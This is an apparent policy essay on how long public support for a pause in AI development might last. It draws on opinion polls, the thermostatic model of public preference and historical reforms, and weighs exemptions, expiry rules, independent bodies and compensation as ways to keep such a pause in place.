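The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey asks whether people would support a ban on developing sentient AI, meaning AI that can have experiences of its own. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) reported in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* that support has grown in each wave.

| Share of Americans (per cent) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
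|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| AI does more harm than good | | | 40 | | 31 | 39 |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | | | 46, then 43 | 36 | 37, then 43 | |
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 58 | | 62 | 66 | | |

The share of people who feared extinction fell from 46 to 36 per cent in about 20 months, a decline of roughly 15 per cent a year. By coincidence, fear fades at the same rate in the invented example where support for a pause lasts five and a half years. But the share of people who are worried doesn't measure how strongly they feel, and the decline didn't continue.

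It was also partly reasonable for people to relax in those years, because there was no pause to explain the lack of a catastrophe.

The reason the worry came back is less clear. No disaster occurred in the spring of 2025, and the Hugging Face breach was still a year away. The 6-point rise in fear of extinction could be partly chance, because the June poll had only 1,112 respondents and a margin of error of about 4 points. Concern about jobs probably explains part of the renewed worry in Gallup's poll. The share of people who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 73 to 79 per cent in the same year. On a similar question from Quinnipiac University (2026), the share rose from 56 to 70 per cent between April 2025 and March 2026.

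If jobs are the main reason, these polls provide little evidence about how long fear of a catastrophe lasts, though worry about jobs could also sustain support for a pause.

### How many people think AI is moving too fast

Several pollsters have asked whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. Their wording and samples differed, so the figures below do not form a trend.

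| Date of survey | Too fast | About right | Too slow | No opinion | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% | 60% |
| 17–23 February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| 9–11 May 2026 | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| 29 May–1 June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| 24–28 September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

The 2023 figures come from *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults. YouGov ran both the early May poll (YouGov, 2026) and the one that ended on 1 June (YouGov, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the results of the September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago.

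The 6-point fall between YouGov's two polls, taken three weeks apart, may come from a difference in the answer options. The answers in the first poll add up to 100 per cent, so people apparently couldn't say they were unsure. Among people with an opinion, the share who thought AI was moving too fast was slightly higher in the second poll. The lower figure in September came from a different pollster, so it doesn't prove that worry was fading.

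In YouGov's May polls, Democrats were only 5 to 9 points more likely than Republicans to think AI was moving too fast. In AP-NORC's September poll, the gap was 22 points, with 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans holding that view. The change of pollster may explain some of the increase. But President Trump rejected a slowdown that month, and some Republicans may have followed him. If so, a president who opposed a pause could reduce support for it much faster than a quiet period would.

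Other polls from September also found widespread worry. In a Quinnipiac poll that Roser includes, 73 per cent of people were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. They were also optimistic about scientific advances from AI. Many people therefore already see both the danger and the benefits.

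### Few people put AI near the top of their concerns

People can agree with a policy in a poll without caring much about it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues.

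Even voters who expected extinction rarely ranked AI highly. Of every 100 voters, 27 thought extinction was likely, and only 2 of those 27 (about 7 per cent) put AI in their top two. Among the other 73, 4 did (about 5 per cent). The difference between the two groups could be due entirely to rounding.

Perhaps these voters think the danger is far off, or that politicians can't do anything about it. Some may also not have answered very seriously. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would wipe out humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine listed causes of extinction. AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change.

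A politician who opposes a pause may have little to fear from the two-thirds of voters who think AI is moving too fast, if hardly any of them will vote on that basis. Companies that would lose billions from a pause care much more about the issue. Voters' low interest probably makes a pause harder to start and easier for lobbyists to weaken, but it also makes voters unlikely to campaign against a pause once it is in place.

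Jain's survey took place before the Hugging Face breach and the warnings from company heads, so AI may have become more important to voters since then. By October, data centres had become prominent in major midterm races, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

Opposition to data centres has grown much faster than general worry about AI. Gizmodo's *Americans Are Starting to Really Hate Data Centers* reports that, in surveys by Heatmap Pro, the share of people who would oppose a data centre near their home rose from 42 to 71 per cent in nine months. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* reports that opposition rose 12 points to 61 per cent between spring and summer 2026. Over the same months, people's views on regulating AI and on how it will affect the country hardly changed. A moratorium on data centres could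 therefore win supporters who have not become more afraid of AI.

### What happens when a poll mentions benefits or China

Opponents of a pause would constantly remind people of what they were missing, whereas most poll questions leave this out. In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov tested whether a reminder makes a difference. It randomly divided 1,000 adult citizens into three groups and asked each whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development:

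- The first group got only that question. In this group, 57 per cent supported a pause and 22 per cent opposed it.
- The second group first read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". Support was 61 per cent and opposition 19 per cent.
- The third group read the same text and also the critics' reply, that the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with enormous social and economic benefits. Support was 60 per cent and opposition 20 per cent.

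YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect, which is a fair summary of the figures, but the test was too small to settle much. Each group had only about 333 people, so the margin of error for the difference between two groups is about 7 or 8 points. Support was 1 point lower in the group that saw the reminder, but the reminder's true effect could have been anything from a fall of 8 or 9 points to a rise of 6 or 7.

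The reminder was also weak. It covered benefits only in general terms, and a six-month pause would have delayed them only briefly. It also came two years before AI began to look as if it might soon cure diseases. A patient might respond quite differently if she read that a finished model could help her and that the law forbids its release.

What people were thinking about just before the question may affect their answers more than the reminder does. Earlier that month, a larger YouGov poll used the same text the second group saw and found 69 per cent support, 8 points more. Its respondents had just answered a question about whether AI would overtake human intelligence, but the poll was also closer to the letter's release.

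Later polls have mentioned competition with China, but their questions don't isolate its effect. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025, 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach that would manage AI's risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Each option combined an approach with a reason for it, and "careful" is an easy word to agree with. Someone could want careful development and still oppose a pause. In the September AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 people said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, so the public seems less concerned about the rivalry than the president is.

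Support for slowing down seems weaker when people can choose a less drastic policy. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* tested replies to the argument that America should build more data centres to create jobs and compete with China. A reply that favoured building them with protections for consumers and the environment did 40 points better than the alternative, and Navigator concluded that such protections appeal more than slowing or stopping construction. Opponents of a pause could accept that people are worried and offer them safeguards without a slowdown.

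Researchers testing such messages further also need to choose their participants carefully. Many use Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS survey to 1,510 people from Prolific and 1,099 from a more representative sample. Support for the ban on sentient AI was 57 per cent on Prolific and 66 per cent in the other sample, and the Prolific participants also thought AI was less risky. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI did not reliably explain the gap, so researchers can't simply correct for it.

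### Why fewer people would say "too fast" during a pause

People who say AI is moving too fast are comparing its actual pace with the pace they would like. Their answer can change because either one has changed. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien made this point about government spending in 1995, in *The Public as Thermostat*. He defined people's relative preference as:

relative preference = preferred level − actual level

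Wlezien found that Americans' demand for more spending tended to fall when spending rose, much as a thermostat turns off the heat once a room has warmed up, even though nobody has changed its setting. In 1980, for example, many Americans wanted to spend more on defence, but far fewer did after President Reagan increased the defence budget.

A pause would have the same effect on answers about the pace of AI. Suppose AI development today has a speed of 10, and a complete halt is 0. Out of 100 people, 14 want a speed of 2, 20 want 4, 30 want 6, 27 want 10 and 9 want 12. These numbers are invented, but they produce nearly the same answers as the September AP-NORC poll. Now suppose a pause cuts the speed to 4 and nobody changes their mind about the right speed. The number of people who want slower development would fall from 64 to 14, and the number who want faster development would rise from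 9 to 66.

| Actual speed | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (today) | 64 | 27 | 9 |
| 6 (a milder pause) | 34 | 30 | 36 |
| 4 (the pause) | 14 | 20 | 66 |

The share who say "too fast" falls from 64 to 14 per cent as soon as people notice the pause, but 64 of the 100 people would still choose the pause over a return to the old speed. They include the 30 people who want a speed of 6, which is closer to the pause's speed of 4 than to the old speed of 10. Newspapers would probably still report that the public had turned against the pause.

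However, those 30 people would join the 36 who want an even faster pace in voting to loosen the pause from 4 to 6. So public opinion could push a government to relax a strict pause even if people were as afraid of AI as before, and that pressure could stop once the pause was milder.

Now suppose that fear does fade, and everyone's preferred speed rises by 2. At a speed of 4, 86 people would say AI was moving too slowly, and support for the pause over the old speed would fall from 64 to 34 per cent. But most of the rise in "too slow" answers would have come before anyone's fear faded, when the number went from 9 to 66.

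Polls may already show the same effect in the other direction. More people now say AI is moving too fast than said so in 2023. Some of them may want the same pace as they did then but have noticed that AI is advancing faster.

Public opinion works like a thermostat only if people notice that policy has changed. They are more likely to notice a large increase in defence spending than a limit on training runs, which would leave their chatbots unchanged. During a pause, companies would also keep finding new uses for existing models, and some workers would keep losing their jobs to them. Many people might therefore still say that AI was moving too fast, even if the pause had cut its pace by more than half.

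Questions about worry have a similar problem. Someone who thinks a pause is working should worry less that AI will end the human race while the pause lasts, but may be as sure as before that lifting the pause would be dangerous.

Today's polls therefore can't show how support for a pause would change once one began. They measure demand for slower development when development is fast and nobody is giving up benefits to slow it down. To track support during a pause, pollsters would need questions whose meaning doesn't depend on the current pace, such as whether companies should be allowed to train models more powerful than any that existed in 2026. They would also need to ask these questions before the pause, for comparison. The AIMS question about a ban on sentient AI is already of this kind, although someone could support that ban out of concern for the AI rather than fear of it.

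## Ways to make support last, and what they cost

Supporters of an AI pause can design it to depend less on how people feel about it. They can let people keep the AI they already use, keep publishing evidence about the danger, settle in advance how the pause will end, let unelected officials decide when to end it, and compensate those who lose by it. All of these measures have drawbacks. More generally, a rule that protects a pause from a passing mood will also make it harder to end for good reasons.

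### Why some reforms outlast the mood that produced them

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed several American reforms for years after Congress passed them. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, and later Congresses opened new ones. Airline deregulation, which began in 1978, lasted. Congress abolished the agency that had controlled fares, so airlines had nobody to ask for their old protection. They also bought planes and built route networks that made sense only under the new rules.

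Patashnik concluded that a reform is safest when it breaks up the institutions its opponents would use and when people invest on the assumption that it will stay. An AI pause is weak on the second condition because its main effect is to stop investment. Companies that test models or monitor chips would benefit from keeping the pause, and so might companies that sell products built on existing models. But they would be small compared with the chip makers and developers opposing it.

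Policies can also undermine their own support, as Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver described in *When Policies Undo Themselves* (2015). A policy may cause unforeseen losses to groups that are already organised, politicians may exploit voters' aversion to loss, and new alternatives may make the policy look worse than it did at the start. All of this could happen to a pause, particularly if opponents offered voters safeguards without a slowdown.

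One American law failed this way within about 17 months. In 1988 Congress extended Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, to cover catastrophic medical bills. Higher-income retirees had to pay a new surtax, which began before most of the benefits did. Older people protested angrily, including many who would never have owed the surtax, and Congress repealed the law in late 1989. Like an AI pause, the law imposed a burden at once in return for protection against something that might never happen.

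### Leaving people the AI they already use

Exemptions reduce the benefits that people feel they are giving up. People could keep using existing models, and researchers could still train narrow systems, such as one that predicts protein shapes. In the invented example where support lasts five and a half years, halving the benefits people feel they are giving up would make it last about 2.8 years longer. The outcry over Fable 5 suggests that a pause needs this kind of exemption to last beyond its first month.

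In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours an international halt, published a draft treaty that would cap the computation developers can use in training but preserve access to current AI applications.

The ozone treaty relied on exemptions as well as cheap substitutes. Rich countries stopped making CFCs for most purposes by 1996, but for more than a decade afterwards asthma patients could still buy inhalers that contained them. This avoided a fight with people who couldn't breathe without their medicine and did little harm to the ozone layer.

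Exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, were looser. Rich countries had agreed to give it up by 2005, but that year the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of its former use, largely for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Phasing them out took roughly another decade. They shrank probably because the government had to keep reapplying for them and show each time that growers still had no good alternative.

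A medical AI is harder to recognise than an inhaler, because the most useful model for a drug researcher may be a general one, whose abilities would also help someone design a weapon or a better AI. A company could call such a model medical, or keep improving an old model through reinforcement learning and say that it had built nothing new. Inspectors would therefore have to judge a system by what it can do, whatever its developer says it is for, and keep checking it as it changed.

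If AI is dangerous and leaks through exemptions raised the yearly risk under a pause from 0.5 to 2 per cent, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years would more than triple.

### Publishing what the tests find

Regular test results and incident reports would give people current evidence, so their worry would depend less on an old scare. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside each company who would report incidents, and he compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

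The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 plan to delay superintelligence (AI smarter than humans in every way) until 2040, proposes a much more open arrangement. Its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo wants companies to reveal "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, according to Axios' *First look*. Openness is also part of the reply to the critic Séb Krier, who had complained that a small elite would decide which research to allow. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* acknowledges that American and Chinese regulators would ban the most dangerous research, but says that anyone could inspect the evidence behind each ban.

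Aviation shows that an industry can stay careful between disasters. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers about mistakes, most of which hurt nobody, so airlines can learn from errors without waiting for a crash. But pilots know that crashes happen, whereas people who are less sure of a danger can find near misses reassuring. A report on an AI incident should therefore explain how close the incident came to causing harm and what prevented it.

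The main drawback for supporters of the pause is that some test results will be good. If demanding tests keep finding nothing wrong, support should fall, and a government that hid those results would be keeping people afraid on false grounds. It could reduce the temptation to hide them by promising to publish every result on fixed dates. Good results could also be misleading, since companies would learn to do well on the published tests. Full reports would sometimes reveal weaknesses that attackers could use, so evaluators would have to withhold some details, and sceptics would wonder what else they were hiding.

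### Settling in advance how the pause ends

If people know what must happen before a pause ends, a quiet year looks less like proof that the pause was pointless. Amodei thinks the question about slowing down has always been how to use the extra time. The best condition for ending a pause would be that researchers have finished the work it was meant to give them time for. A law might, for instance, let developers pass the limit once outside testers catch 90 per cent of the faults that researchers deliberately plant in models near it.

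Meeting a precise condition would be much harder to fake than passing "comprehensive legislation", but the condition can become outdated as methods change, and companies will aim for the number rather than what it is meant to measure. If nobody ever meets the condition, the pause becomes a permanent ban, even though no legislature voted for one.

Legislators also have to choose whether a pause ends or continues if they take no further action. In 1994, Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. By 2004, polls found that about two-thirds of Americans wanted to keep the ban, and President George W. Bush had said he would sign an extension, but Congress let it expire.

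Whether a pause law expires or continues by default matters a great deal, as a simple calculation shows. Passing an American law requires the agreement of the House, the Senate and usually the president. Suppose each of the three has the same chance of favouring the pause, independently of the others. If the law expires unless Congress renews it, the pause continues only if all three favour it, whereas if the law stays in force until Congress repeals it, the pause ends only if all three oppose it.

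| Chance that each of the three favours the pause | Chance it ends, if it expires unless renewed | Chance it ends, if it continues unless repealed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 49% | 1% |
| 60% | 78% | 6% |
| 30% | 97% | 34% |

The real difference would be smaller, because one party often controls all three. But a fairly popular pause could still easily lapse if it had an expiry date, while an unpopular one without an expiry date would survive about two votes in three, perhaps long after the reasons for it had gone. Lawfare criticises state AI laws that lack expiry dates (sunset clauses) because without them legislators have no guaranteed chance to amend a law that proves more burdensome than they intended.

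As a compromise, the law could continue by default but require a repeal vote on a fixed date, and party leaders could not block that vote. Legislators would have to defend the pause in public, and it couldn't lapse merely because they were busy.

### Giving the decision to an independent body

Many countries let an independent central bank set interest rates, because a government facing an election is tempted to cut them too far. Voters enjoy the growth before the inflation arrives. Lifting an AI pause could be tempting in the same way, because the new products would arrive before any disaster did.

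In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no obvious loss of growth or jobs. The comparison may overstate the effect of independence, because countries with strong opposition to inflation are also more likely to create an independent bank.

Critics usually object that voters never consented to the decisions of officials they can't remove. Britain addressed this in 1997 by letting the elected government set the inflation target and the Bank of England choose the interest rate to meet it. A legislature could similarly decide how much risk from AI is acceptable and leave a technical body to judge whether a model meets that standard.

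Leaving the decision to experts, as governments do with central banks, works less well for AI. Statisticians publish inflation figures every month, so everyone can see whether a central bank is failing. Nobody can measure the risk from an unbuilt model that precisely. Estimates would differ so much that the experts would in effect be choosing how much danger to accept in exchange for better medicine, which most people would call a political choice. The experts would probably also become too cautious, as drug regulators often do.

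A leader can also override legal independence. Turkey's president dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021, and inflation later passed 80 per cent.

Leaving the decision to the companies would be worse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that his company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. An independent body would have a milder conflict of interest, because many of the people qualified to run it have worked at these companies or hope to. International deals need a decision-maker too, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the AI Futures Project's plan has no actual decision procedures.

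The United States found a useful middle way when it closed military bases after the Cold War. Members of Congress wanted to save their local bases, so independent commissions drew up lists of closures. Congress could reject a whole list but couldn't remove individual bases, and it never rejected one. An AI commission could propose each change to the limit under the same rule. Elected politicians would keep a veto, but companies would find it harder to win individual exceptions.

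### Paying those who lose

Compensation is meant to weaken the organised opposition to a pause. Germany paid it for its nuclear phase-out, but only after the government lost in court. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four power companies about 2.4 billion euros for their losses, and the companies dropped their legal claims. The phase-out then survived the energy crisis of 2022, though the presence of an anti-nuclear party in the coalition probably mattered more than the compensation.

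AI companies could ask for far more. Karpf notes that Anthropic has been telling investors about a potential market of 30 trillion dollars. If a company claimed that a pause had cost it even 1 per cent of that, the bill would be 300 billion dollars, and voters who dislike AI companies would not want to pay it.

A government could instead give companies something that is valuable only while the restriction lasts. In 1990 Congress limited emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, and gave power companies permits they could sell. Companies that cut their emissions early had spare permits, so they had a reason to defend the limit. Patashnik counts this among the reforms that lasted, although later rules and court rulings had made the permits almost worthless by 2012. Tradable permits for AI training might lead some developers to defend a pause. But they would have the same reason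 to defend it after it had become useless, and new companies would have to buy permits from old ones.

The public could also receive a share of the gains from AI. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States starts paying everyone a "citizen's dividend" in 2033. The dividend is 25,000 dollars a year at first and 1.6 million dollars by 2035, after adjusting for falling prices, according to *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), a favourable account by a blogger who wrote a little of the plan.

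These sums assume economic growth that no country has ever had. The larger problem is that the plan ties the dividend to computing power, so people would get more money if the world built more chips and ran more AI. The dividend would give them a reason to support the regime as a whole but also a reason to loosen its limits. Alaska, for example, has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. The payment is very popular, but it is unlikely to turn Alaskans against drilling.

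Anthropic's economic proposals, which include wage insurance and an expanded safety net, are meant to help people whom AI harms, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The proposals could reduce demand for a pause, but they would not compensate anyone who lost out because of one, and no payment could fully compensate a patient who died before a delayed treatment arrived.

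### What the slowdown plans say about lasting

The AI Futures Project thinks a deal to slow AI might not last, which is one of the main reasons its plan lets AI keep advancing. The United States and China would agree on a ceiling for AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it at about the level of the best human experts, then spend several years using AI systems of that level for alignment research. People would keep getting new benefits from AI, so patients, for example, would have less reason to resent the ceiling.

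hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, a blogger's guide to the plan, quotes its authors as saying that even a well-run complete halt "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". They would prefer a halt if they thought the deal was stable and that building more capable AI early on would not help much with safety. Their doubts about stability come mainly from arms control. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted about three decades. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, Alexander notes, barely lasted two years.

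They estimate a roughly 48 per cent chance that their own deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6 per cent a year, and a 20-year deal would have a 27 per cent chance of surviving intact.

The proposal also includes a measure meant to deter both sides from breaking the deal. China would put its new data centres in Canada and the United States would put its own in Mongolia, so that each side's machines would be close to the other's forces. Each side would then expect to lose its machines if the deal collapsed. This does not help maintain public support, and Friedman argues that it could tempt a government to seize or destroy the machines during a false alarm.

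The plan is weakest on domestic politics. It assumes that American leaders act wisely throughout, and hardlyworking1 asks how anyone would "get and sustain the political will". In Alexander's account of the plan, trustworthy AI forecasters would advise voters and politicians and persuade them of what would happen without good policies. But a pause would need support before such forecasters existed, and people who distrust AI are unlikely to accept an AI's advice on how to restrain it.

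Friedman argues more generally that inspectors can find out whether a country is keeping a deal but can't give it a reason to continue. He would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and domestic laws that could survive a change of leader. This approach sounds much more durable, but it would restrain AI less in the years when the danger might be growing fastest.

MIRI's researchers admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't yet exist. They give far more detail on verifying that countries comply than on keeping voters' support. Amodei tries to limit how much political will his proposal would need. Progress would "still seem fast", he writes, and coordination would let companies slow down without losing commercial advantage. That might make pacing easier to sustain than a halt, but pacing would provide less safety.

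### When a pause lasts too long

A pause can end too early, but it can also continue for years after the reasons for it have gone, as the American ban on supersonic flight may have done. The people harmed by such a pause may never know that it harmed them.

Golden Rice is an example of the harm that delaying a technology may do. In 1999 scientists added genes to rice so that it would produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of this vitamin blinds and kills many children in poor countries. The first versions contained too little beta-carotene to help much, but opposition and slow approvals then held back better ones. The Philippines allowed farmers to grow the rice in 2021, but a court there revoked the approval in 2024. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life to a decade of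 delay. The estimate depends on many people growing and eating the rice, which is uncertain, but even a tenth of that loss would be terrible, given that the rice is not known to have harmed anyone.

The right length for an AI pause depends on how fast safety research reduces the danger and how much each year of delay costs. Suppose releasing the next generation of AI today carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and research during a pause halves that chance every two years. Suppose also that losing a year of AI's benefits is as bad as a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Both costs can then be counted in the same points:

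| Length of pause | Remaining risk | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 years | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 years | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 6 years | 1.25 | 6 | 7.25 |
| 10 years | 0.3 | 10 | 10.3 |

A four-year pause is best, and a ten-year pause is slightly worse than none. But if the loss from each year of delay were only a tenth as large, ten years would be best. People who think a catastrophe would end humanity, and who care about all the future generations who would never live, will put that loss even lower. If safety research makes no progress during the pause, however, the remaining risk stays at 10 and every year of delay is wasted.

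Alexander adds costs that the table leaves out. By the plan's estimates, inspectors could find about 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, and a government could use the rest to build dangerous AI in secret, but this would take more than a decade. Better chips and methods would eventually let much smaller groups do the same. AI might also help prevent other disasters, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war, so delaying it leaves people exposed to those for longer. Alexander concludes that a delay should last decades at most.

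These are reasons to protect a pause strongly at first and weakly later. In the table, the first two years remove five points of risk and the last four remove less than one. A law could, for example, keep the pause in place by default for three or four years, then let it expire unless an independent body found specific dangers that more time would reduce and Congress agreed. The burden of proof would then move to the pause's supporters as the likely gain from waiting shrank. Some of them would object that they need the least help in the early years, when people are still afraid, and that the pause would become fragile just as the fear wore off. They would be right, but if they can't give a convincing reason to continue the pause after four years, it should probably end.

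### Whether to keep people afraid

Supporters could also try to keep fear from fading by repeating the most frightening warnings. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined studies of more than 27,000 people and found that frightening messages moderately changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The messages worked better when they told people what they could do about the danger, and when they called for a single action rather than a repeated one. Fear might therefore be more useful for passing a pause than for maintaining it.

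Warnings that don't come true can do harm. In 2009 Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornado casualties with how often recent warnings in the same area had been false alarms. Where false alarms were substantially more common, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people than otherwise expected, presumably because fewer took shelter. AI warnings are even easier to discredit, because most people have seen pictures of a tornado but not of the kind of disaster these warnings describe.

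Dated predictions carry the most risk. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed far fewer, and people who doubt environmental warnings still bring up his prediction. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that, given how fast AI was improving, a swarm of AI agents like the one in the Hugging Face breach might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If companies slow down and nothing happens by September 2027, he won't have been wrong, but opponents could quote the date and leave out that he was assuming AI would keep improving that fast.

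Honest supporters can state the condition their warning depends on every time they give it, along with a probability and the evidence that would lower it. This will frighten fewer people than confidently predicting disaster. But someone who believes the risk is 5 per cent and tells voters it is 50 leads them to accept sacrifices they might otherwise refuse, and has no good answer when they ask why nothing has happened. Supporters could make their case without exaggerating, because a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe is far more than most people would accept from an aeroplane or a power station.
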